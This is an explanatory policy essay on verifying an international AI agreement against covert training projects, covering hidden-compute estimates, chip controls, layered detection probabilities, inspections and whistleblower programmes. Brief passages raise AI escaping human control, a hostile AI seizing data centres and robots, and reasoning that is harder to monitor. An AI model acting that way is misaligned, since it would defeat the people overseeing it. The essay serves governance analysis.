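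The real decline could be slower. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, so a small project would gain little from them. A project that has to discover its own improvements, rather than copy published methods, also needs chips for experiments. A model that is alarming in 2026 may be harmless ten years later if other countries have much better models and have used them to repair their software and defences. This last point does not address the fear that a model could escape human control.

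A commenter on the plan argued that its main tripwire should be whether frontier AI still needs large amounts of compute, which the plan had left as a background assumption. An agreement could do this by defining the significant quantity as a capability and having experts recalculate the number of chips needed for it every year. The nuclear quantities have lasted for decades, but a chip limit fixed for that long would almost certainly become far too high.

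### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed public estimate of the size of a covert project is the AI Futures Project's modelling for Plan A. The modelling assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before an agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The median estimate is that China could obtain about 0.5% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%.

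The word "unambiguous" matters because American officials might well have suspicions they couldn't prove. The range is also lower than past smuggling would suggest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled compute makes up about 3% of the world's total. The project assumes much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. If enforcement were only as good as it was up to 2025, the true figure could easily be above the range.

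For today's stock of about 50 million H100e, the interval is 50,000 to 700,000 H100e, with a median of 250,000. The median amount could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in under four months.

Readers of the plan have seen two larger figures. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. In a separate discussion, a reader quoted a median of 1.5 million H100e. The 500,000 H100e are 0.25% of the world's stock in that branch, or half the median share, while 1.5 million would be 0.5% of a stock of 300 million. A member of the project behind the plan added that the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for the chance that somebody detects the covert project.

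In the branch, the covert project seems to reach superintelligence only around 2044. A reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in about one, especially if it could read their published algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute and that the covert project has far less of it.

Another of the project's estimates allows a rough check. Tom Davidson reports it in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate, about five times faster. If a leading company would have used 20 million H100e for research (an invented figure), a covert project with 500,000 would have one fortieth as much and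 be about 13 times slower. It would need about 13 years to do one year of the company's work, which is close to what happens in the branch.

With 1.5 million H100e, the same calculation gives about six years, so the covert project would finish well within a ten-year agreement. Leaked algorithms would speed it up further, while worn-out chips and discovery would slow or stop it. The reassuring result in the branch depends a good deal on the project having only a third as much computing power.

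This may help explain why one of the plan's authors puts the risk as high as 20%, although Rodriguez and Cox report that such a project couldn't keep pace. The 20% covers roughly the first ten years and includes cases in which a covert project is merely on track to overtake the participants, who then have to speed up in response. The author calls it an all-things-considered estimate, so it isn't a direct output of the model. The author also thinks that neither side may attempt a significant covert project. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, an overall risk of 20% would mean that half of all attempts succeeded or came close.

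The author puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens over the same period at about 50%. The author thinks outcomes would be slightly better after a breakdown than after a successful covert project, but not by enough to make the covert project the bigger worry.

The project thinks the United States could probably divert a similar share of world compute in secret, but it has analysed this case less closely. Diversion may be easier for the United States because it has more compute. Forethought puts the American share before the agreement at 80% and the Chinese share at 8%. Diverting 0.5% of the world's compute would therefore take about 0.6% of the American stock but more than 6% of the Chinese stock, unless China obtained the chips abroad. Chinese officials would presumably want the American case modelled as carefully as the Chinese one before signing an agreement.

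The agreement's start date also affects how dangerous a given cluster is. A member of the project says covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. A covert project that starts with a copy of such a system needs to make much less progress of its own. In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, but the same member would prefer to start significantly earlier.

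One reader thought that even the median was far too high by an absolute standard. If a program equivalent to a human brain needs one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, 1.5 million H100e running at peak speed could run about 1.5 million such programs, which would be an enormous research staff. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write such a program. But if somebody found a far more efficient way to build AI, the objection would still apply, because the size of the legal fleet would not reduce the size of this hidden workforce.

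### How much progress would reach a covert project

A covert project can build on discoveries that others publish, and it can try to steal the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers that training produces. Stolen weights give the thief the benefit of the compute used to train the model.

One of the plan's authors compares three policies for handling research:

- **Full research transparency.** Companies publish all their training code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secret.
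- **Filtered transparency.** A selected group of auditors and researchers sees the code while cut off from the outside world for a long time. The group passes on safety information that the governments have agreed to release.
- **Strict secrecy.** The auditors are cut off in the same way and send out almost nothing, perhaps only a periodic yes or no.

| Policy | Algorithm and data progress that leaks | Weights stolen | Total progress reaching a covert project | Safety-relevant information reaching the public |
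|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Under full transparency, the total is

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%.

The author's own table labels the first column as progress "defended", but the totals work only if it shows the progress that leaks.

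Suppose the open projects improve 100-fold, with a factor of ten from algorithms and another from compute. Measured in factors of ten, that is a gain of two, and a covert project that receives 38% of it gains 0.76. This multiplies the effective size of its cluster by 10^0.76, or about 5.8. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e would then be equivalent to 2.9 million at the old level of technology. It would be equivalent to about 1.5 million under filtered transparency and about 690,000 under strict secrecy. In all three cases the covert project falls further behind the open ones but gets closer to any fixed level of danger.

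These percentages are judgements, and they depend heavily on the equal split between algorithms and compute. If only a quarter of progress came from algorithms and data, full transparency would leak about 24%, the same as filtered transparency in the table. If three-quarters did, it would leak about 53%. This is why Plan A calls for the open projects to improve mainly by adding chips.

They accept the leaks because publication would let many outside researchers check whether new methods are safe, and would make it harder for one company or country to gain too much power. They also hope companies will do less research if competitors can copy the results. A commenter replied that being first would still be worth a lot, and that people could use published techniques to improve models whose weights are already public. Another commenter, who had interviewed Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors,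 said Dean agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

Secrecy is a weaker safeguard when the likely cheats are governments. Another participant in the discussion proposed restricting research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials permanently stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A critic pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. This would keep the algorithm from criminals and small companies, but governments have far more hidden chips than either.

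### Letting the legal stock grow

Plan A deals with hidden chips partly by making them a smaller share of the total. Forethought calculates from the plan's growth rates that the world's compute would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Starting from 300 million H100e, that gives 30 billion in 2033 and 3 trillion in 2040. A hidden cluster of 1.5 million H100e would fall from 0.5% of the total in 2030 to 0.005% in 2033 and 0.00005% in 2040. These growth rates are highly speculative because they assume that robots build much of the industry, but even a much smaller expansion would greatly reduce the hidden cluster's share.

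Davidson objects that the legal chips would become the danger, because the agreement would hold back software just before an intelligence explosion while the hardware to drive one kept accumulating. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that ten times the compute makes the explosion five times faster. At that rate, if the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than if there had been no agreement, and one that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks. If the agreement broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day.

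Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and the participating governments would ban the ones they thought too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

Growth in the legal fleet changes where a violation is likely to happen. A hidden cluster of 1.5 million H100e running for a year does as much computing as a legal fleet of 30 billion does in 26 minutes. A government that controlled a large part of that fleet would have little need for secret buildings, because it could misuse declared chips for a few days if it could deceive or disable the monitoring. As the fleet grows, undeclared compute therefore becomes less important and the checks at declared sites become much more important.

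One of the plan's authors agrees that unmanaged growth could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. The plan would address this through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep working. If one country cheated, its rival could withhold permission and destroy the buildings, and the owner would have reason to wreck them itself before the rival could seize them. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in storage, so both could return to roughly their old balance afterwards.

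Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough, because an intelligence explosion that takes a week leaves no time to argue about the evidence. He is most worried that the other country would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that governments might let highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, though many people would find this as alarming as the original problem.

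Davidson's preferred alternative is to freeze the supply of hardware and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The stock would stay at 300 million, so the hidden cluster would remain at 0.5% and a chip count would not have to become more precise each year. But software leaks more easily than hardware. If all progress came from algorithms and data, the leakage estimates above imply that 67% of it would reach a covert project under full transparency and 14% under strict secrecy. Davidson would try to limit this with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on the chips that legal projects use.

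The freeze also has a safety drawback. Developers with plenty of compute can use less efficient models that write out their reasoning in words people can read, but those with less may have to rely on models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. He leans towards starting with the freeze because governments could later decide to build more chips, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

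### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A freeze still leaves hundreds of millions of H100e in use. Krueger's proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* would remove most of them, along with the factories that could replace them. A hidden cluster would then be much larger relative to the remaining compute. The table compares the policies after ten years, ignoring wear, for a hidden cluster of 1.5 million H100e. The 99% figure for dismantling is invented.

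| Policy | Legal stock after ten years | Hidden cluster as a share of legal stock |
|---|---|---|
| Growth under Plan A | 3 trillion H100e | 0.00005% |
| Hardware freeze | 300 million H100e | 0.5% |
| Dismantling 99% of known chips | 3 million H100e | 50% |

In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the plan's authors said that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could give a covert project a larger advantage. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over a rapidly growing industry. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, the same project could be only a few years from automating AI research by 2040, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart development safely.

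The commenter who had suggested dismantling was less worried. They argued that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would obviously be serious about avoiding advanced AI, and that China and the United States probably wouldn't want to cheat. They also thought espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it.

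Another participant answered that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by slightly exceeding it. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. History has examples of countries keeping their word and of countries cheating, and the 70% figure is a guess that can't settle the question.

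Wear would gradually weaken the project. If chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, about 13,500 of an original 100,000 would still work after ten years. Better algorithms could more than make up for this loss. With a tenfold improvement, the remaining chips could do as much as 135,000 could with the original algorithms, and with a 100-fold improvement, as much as 1.35 million. But a project with so few chips for experiments might struggle to find improvements that large, and without an AI industry there would be few new discoveries to copy.

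Making replacements in secret would be very hard. ASML's most advanced machines print chip circuits using extreme-ultraviolet light. A participant in the discussion cited press reports that China had been trying for years to build its own version with help from former ASML employees. A team completed a prototype in 2025, and the government's target for working chips was 2028. A country that finished such a machine before the agreement could hide it, but would also need the rest of a chip factory and a supply of specialised materials.

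Supporters of dismantling also point out that a secretly trained model would have fewer resources to take over. A hostile AI in Plan A's world could try to seize large legal data centres, robots and drones. Without them, its owner would have to build an industry, which others would probably notice and attack. This argument is fairly convincing for threats that depend on a slow industrial build-up. It is weaker for hacking, or for a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, because neither requires many robots.

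Hidden chips might also become easier to find over time. One commenter listed several reasons: new officials might disapprove of the project, staff might talk, intelligence agencies would have more years to search, and buy-back programmes would tempt people to sell. If hidden chips were found or sold back faster than algorithms improved, a dismantling agreement would become safer the longer it lasted. The world could then restart AI development when nobody had many chips, which would limit the speed of any later race.

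## Which measures together could bound the chance of secret training

A verifier who runs several checks on a rival and gets no alarm has learned something, and how much depends on how often the checks would all have missed a real project. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival runs a covert project. It compares chip records, searches for suspicious sites and pays informants. If a project exists, these checks would find it with chances of 50%, 40% and 30%. These figures are illustrative, like all the detection chances in this section, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is

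0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%.

If no check raises an alarm, the chance that the rival runs a covert project falls to

(0.10 × 0.21) / (0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90) ≈ 2.3%.

The chip records alone would have brought it down to 5.3%, so the two weaker checks more than halve the remaining risk.

Good checks can also lower the starting figure. If a 79% chance of discovery deters half of the governments that would otherwise cheat, the calculation starts from 5% and ends at 1.1%. But the governments that still try are presumably the ones most confident of hiding a project, so the checks would miss them more than 21% of the time.

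### Checks that fail together

The 2.3% figure depends on the checks failing independently. At the other extreme, the site search and the informants might find only projects that the chip records would have exposed anyway. The chance that all the checks miss a covert project would then be 50%, and the chance that one exists when no alarm has been raised would be 5.3%.

The truth probably lies in between, because some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose half of covert projects are careless and half are well run.

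| Project | Found by chip records | Found by site search | Found by informants | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80% | 70% | 50% | 3% |
| Well run | 20% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 34% |

Each check finds the same share of projects as before, but the chance that a covert project exists when no alarm has been raised is now 3.6%. If there is one, there is a 96% chance that it is well run, so repeating the same checks helps less than one might hope. A second year without an alarm would lower the chance of a covert project to 2.3%, a level that independent checks would have reached in the first year.

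Checks are more likely to fail together if a cheat can read the full list in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the verification system, so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential. A cheat would then have to prepare for checks it doesn't know about.

A cheat can also choose the easiest way to break the rules. If auditors would detect forbidden work on declared chips 95% of the time but an undeclared cluster only 40% of the time, a rational cheat builds the undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They also warn that a cheat could combine a small undeclared cluster with some unlogged work on declared chips, keeping each below the limit. Setting each limit at half the amount that matters would guard against this.

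### False alarms

Checks sometimes raise an alarm about an honest country. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. If the checks are independent, an honest country gets through the year without an alarm only 73% of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore slightly weaker evidence of honesty, and the chance of a covert project after a year with no alarms is 3.1% instead of 2.3%.

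False alarms matter more when the verifier has to decide how to respond to an alarm. At least one check would raise an alarm in 32% of cases, and only about a quarter of those cases would involve a real project. If two or more checks raised an alarm in the same year, the chance of a real project would be 58%. A government that waited for a second alarm before acting would do nothing about 65% of real projects.

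### Finding a project in time

A 5% chance of discovery each month gives a 46% chance over a year, because

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

This helps only if discovery comes before the training ends, or at least before the cheat has used the model to gain an advantage.

| When discovery could happen | Chance at 5% a month |
|---|---|
| First month of a 90-day run | 5% |
| Any time in a 90-day run | 14% |
| Any time in a one-year run | 46% |
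| 18 months of construction and a 90-day run | 66% |

If governments need two months to confirm a discovery and respond, they can act before a 90-day training run ends only if they discover it in the first month. Even a 90% chance of discovery at any point in the 90 days would require a monthly chance of about 54%. Watching for construction and chip purchases is therefore much more promising than trying to detect the training itself, unless the cheater already has the chips and a suitable building.

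Inspectors could also check more often. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks faster would raise their cost roughly in proportion, so checking monthly instead of quarterly would cost about three times as much. This applies to checks that inspectors can schedule. Checking more often does little to make an informant come forward sooner.

A year without an alarm also becomes less reassuring over time, because a government that is honest this year may start a project next year. Suppose there is a 2% chance of that every year. If the annual checks are independent and together miss 21% of projects, the chance of a covert project would fall over years without an alarm and level off at about 0.5%. If they miss 50%, it would level off at about 2%.

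### The six layers applied to undeclared compute

Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe is meant to deal with undeclared clusters as well as declared ones. The three hardware layers do this less obviously than the three that rely on people.

| Layer | How it deals with undeclared clusters | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Severe unsolved security problems |
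| Network taps | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work | Needs new devices, and the best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors follow samples of chips from factory to scrapyard | Possible for new chips, hard for old ones |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the cluster | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Staff give themselves away | Could start soon |
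| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources and intercept messages | Already in use |

The sensor layer covers undeclared clusters only through inspectors who follow chips through the supply chain. Baker and colleagues note that this method could swap layers with the sealed servers.

Locked chips, unlike most other measures, could make a hidden cluster useless even if nobody found it. Each chip would slow down unless it regularly received a digitally signed licence. A rival that issued the licences could switch off a country's AI industry, which few governments would accept. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a small set of the country's own chips issues the licences, while the rival monitors all communication with those chips. The rival would learn which chips were in use but could not disable them.

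These locks would have to withstand attacks by a state, and the record so far is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had designed for this kind of protection. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so the only fix is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, and the world now has several times that many AI chips. Research funding has been far smaller. Grants for one leading type of device, which attaches to a chip and enforces rules on its use, came to $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

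All three hardware layers also depend on the same preparatory work. Governments have to find every factory that makes AI chips, so that they can lock or track new chips, and then find the older chips that have no lock. If a state has hidden a factory or a stock of old chips, all three layers fail. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this for locked chips, which they call only partly redundant with the other layers.

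The three layers that rely on people share a weakness too. A state can make it harder to recruit an informant, catch someone lying in an interview or find a spy by picking a few loyal workers, watching them closely and telling each one very little. For undeclared compute, the six layers are therefore better treated as two groups. If each layer misses 40% of covert projects and all six are independent, together they miss 0.4%. If the layers within each group always fail together, the six miss 16%. If no layer detects anything, a 10% starting chance of a covert project then falls to 1.7%, compared with 0.05% if all six are independent.

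The two groups strengthen each other. Defeating a lock requires finding a flaw, tampering with chips or altering their design, and each of these involves people who might talk. An expert with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because the software requires several approvals. Old chips lack this protection because they have no lock to defeat.

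AI systems that replace some of the people on a covert project could become informants. Baker and colleagues suggest training them to refuse forbidden work and report it, though someone on the project could remove that behaviour. That person could also inform on the project, but its leaders would probably choose someone they trusted not to.

An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on people, since the hardware is not ready. With only the measures that rely on people, the same example gives a 40% probability of missing secret training and a 4.3% remaining chance that it is happening.

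### An AI counterpart to the Additional Protocol

AI agreements could start out with the same gap that the Additional Protocol had to fill in nuclear inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. Seven include a register of chip locations, six include challenge inspections and five protect whistleblowers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has all three, along with mandatory reporting and supply-chain tracking, so it is probably the closest AI counterpart to the Additional Protocol.

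Such a protocol would start with wider declarations. A state would list its AI chips by serial number, owner and user, and report what happened to the ones it scrapped. It could also list buildings that might hold a large cluster, such as any site with more than 10 megawatts of power and matching cooling. Most would be factories and ordinary data centres, but the list would still be useful because an inspector who found an unlisted site of that size would have a breach to investigate before knowing what was inside.

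Companies that make chips, memory, transformers and large chillers would separately tell the verifier what they sold and to whom, and the verifier would compare this with what the buyers declared. The nuclear protocol already uses export reports this way.

Inspectors would also need to see more of each declared site. Nuclear inspectors visit a plant during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres, where an undeclared cluster in a hidden room could use the site's power and cooling without attracting attention. Short-notice access to neighbouring buildings would make it harder to put an undeclared cluster next door.

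The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the best precedent for inspecting undeclared sites. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. This right may have deterred some violations, but no member has ever used it, so we know little about how a real inspection of a hostile country's secret site would go. The same paper suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to.

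Since environmental samples cannot reveal AI chips, inspectors would have to be allowed to look inside a site from the start of an AI challenge inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as possible now but labour-intensive. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware testing and continuous monitoring to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

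A state can watch its employees' screens and block their messages, so a telephone line alone would not protect informants. Baker and colleagues propose holding regular meetings between staff and verifiers near the workplace, in an office that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify an informant by the length of a visit. AI researchers should attend, and so should accountants, builders and suppliers' employees.

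Rewards for whistleblowers could help as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that the agency has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward of 10% of the price of 100,000 H100s would be about $300 million. Rewards that large would attract false accusations, so the verifier should pay only when it can confirm the claim.

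Finally, the agreement could protect each side's efforts to monitor the other from outside. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed national technical means and banned interference with them. A similar clause for AI would make it a breach to jam or blind a satellite used to look for data centres.

### What each party can do alone

A company, a government and a pair of rivals can each provide different parts of this system.

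| Who has to agree | Measures available |
|---|---|
| One company | Declaring all the compute it uses, letting suppliers and landlords confirm the totals, freeing staff to report violations |
| One country | Satellites, espionage, financial intelligence, records of its own chip sales, asylum and rewards for foreign informants |
| Allied suppliers and host countries | Factory and memory records, tenants' names, inspections of rented clusters |
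| The rival | Challenge inspections, staff interviews, protected visits for informants, locks on its chips |

The most useful thing a company can do alone is probably to authorise its chip suppliers, cloud providers and banks to tell the auditor directly what they have sold, rented or financed, so that the company no longer controls who answers the auditor's questions. In the earlier example of a sister company that rented 30,000 chips, this would work only if the authorisation covered the whole corporate group. Such an authorisation would do little to reassure a foreign government that thought the company's own government was helping it cheat.

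A country does not need a rival's permission to look for covert projects. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally and that the government track US chip sales. Scher and Thiergart think financial intelligence on covert projects could be ready in less than a year. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking. If dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town, analysts would have a good lead on a possible covert project.

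Unilateral measures reassure only the country that carries them out. If American intelligence finds nothing in China, Chinese officials are no more confident about the United States. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the two countries verify each other independently. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services might rely on this rivalry, because each of the two has a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. The rivalry would offer less assurance if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

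Joint measures will take longer, but governments can prepare for them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and national policy changes now could make later verification cheaper and less of a security risk. For example, a country can start recording new chips made or designed by its own companies, from the factory onwards, and hand over the records if an agreement follows.

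### Responding to an ambiguous alarm

Suppose factory records and declarations leave 30,000 H100e unaccounted for in one province, and satellite images show new chillers at an aluminium plant there. The explanation could be a covert project, or bad bookkeeping and a new air-conditioning system.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts that both sides already use. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors would concentrate on the suspected owner, checking more of its chips and interviewing more of its staff. They could then ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared clusters.

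The last measure is poorly suited to undeclared compute, since turning off the declared clusters doesn't stop a hidden one. It would pressure the suspected government to settle the matter, and would stop it from moving any secret model to declared chips. But it would also seriously harm an innocent country, and most alarms may be false.

Partial penalties are another option. A government might plan many small violations, each too ambiguous to justify severe punishment, and imposing some penalty for each would make that strategy less attractive. The agreement would also have to settle who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

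If these steps took three weeks for an explanation, a month for an investigation and two weeks for argument about further access, they would use up 65 days of a 90-day training run. The agreement should therefore set deadlines and treat a missed deadline as a breach. Daley would also have the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. A government that expects discovery to lead only to a long argument has little reason to fear it.

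An inspection that finds nothing may leave more doubt than there was before the alarm. In the example with false alarms, the chance of a covert project after at least one alarm is 24%. If inspectors with an 80% chance of detecting a real project then visit and find nothing, the chance falls to about 6%, which is still twice that for a country that never triggered an alarm. An honest government that admitted inspectors may resent this remaining suspicion, and hawks in a rival country will probably cite it.

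### Inspections as a cover for spying

A government could invent a lead to get its inspectors into a rival's military base. The rival would expect this, and might refuse even a justified inspection. An independent judge who examined the evidence first could filter out the weakest requests, but the accusing government might have to reveal how it got its information.

An agreement can limit what inspectors learn by restricting what they may look at. To find an undeclared cluster, they mainly need to know whether a building contains many AI chips, which they can often tell by counting servers, without reading files or watching screens. The host could cover unrelated equipment and escort the inspectors, as happens in nuclear inspections. Daley's proposed system likewise uses "managed access" when evidence suggests a violation, with a technical secretariat that both countries govern.

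This approach is hard to apply to classified data centres, where the number of chips may itself be a military secret. Exempting them would give every government an obvious place to hide a project, but including them would mean letting inspectors from a rival, or at least from an international agency, into some of the most sensitive buildings in the country. Scher and colleagues count the possibility that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement.

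Wasil and colleagues expect the amount of access governments will tolerate to depend on how much they distrust each other and how seriously they take the risks of advanced AI. A serious AI accident could lead both sides to accept inspections that neither would discuss today, while a military crisis could make them allow less access.

### Choosing how much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley stresses that the two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work.

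Neither number was obviously right, because the value of an inspection depended on how far instruments could narrow the search. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 6% chance of including it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Three inspections with good leads would therefore be worth more than seven without them. The same is true for inspectors looking for a hidden cluster among thousands of industrial buildings.

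Even if the two governments had agreed on a detection probability, each would still have had to weigh what it expected to gain from an agreement against what it would lose if the other side cheated. Suppose a government thinks that an undetected covert project would do 20 times as much harm as an honest agreement would do good. It should then sign only if the chance of such a project is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The checks at the start of this section would meet that threshold if they were independent, leaving a 2.3% chance, but not if they fully shared their weaknesses, leaving a 5.3% chance.

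Governments are unlikely to agree on any of these inputs. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent might put the ratio at 1,000 and demand a chance below 0.1%. Of the combinations above, only six fully independent layers meet that limit. A government that mainly wants some warning of its rival's progress might accept 10%. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* says that more work could substantially improve its estimates of covert projects and identify further ways to prevent, deter or detect them. Better estimates would help governments argue about the same numbers, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to take.

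The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a number of inspections in 1963. Later that year they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspectors. Both countries went on testing weapons underground for more than 25 years. AI negotiators could make a similar bargain by restricting only training runs that need a very large cluster. That would be much easier to verify, but it would also permit whatever a developer could do with a smaller cluster.
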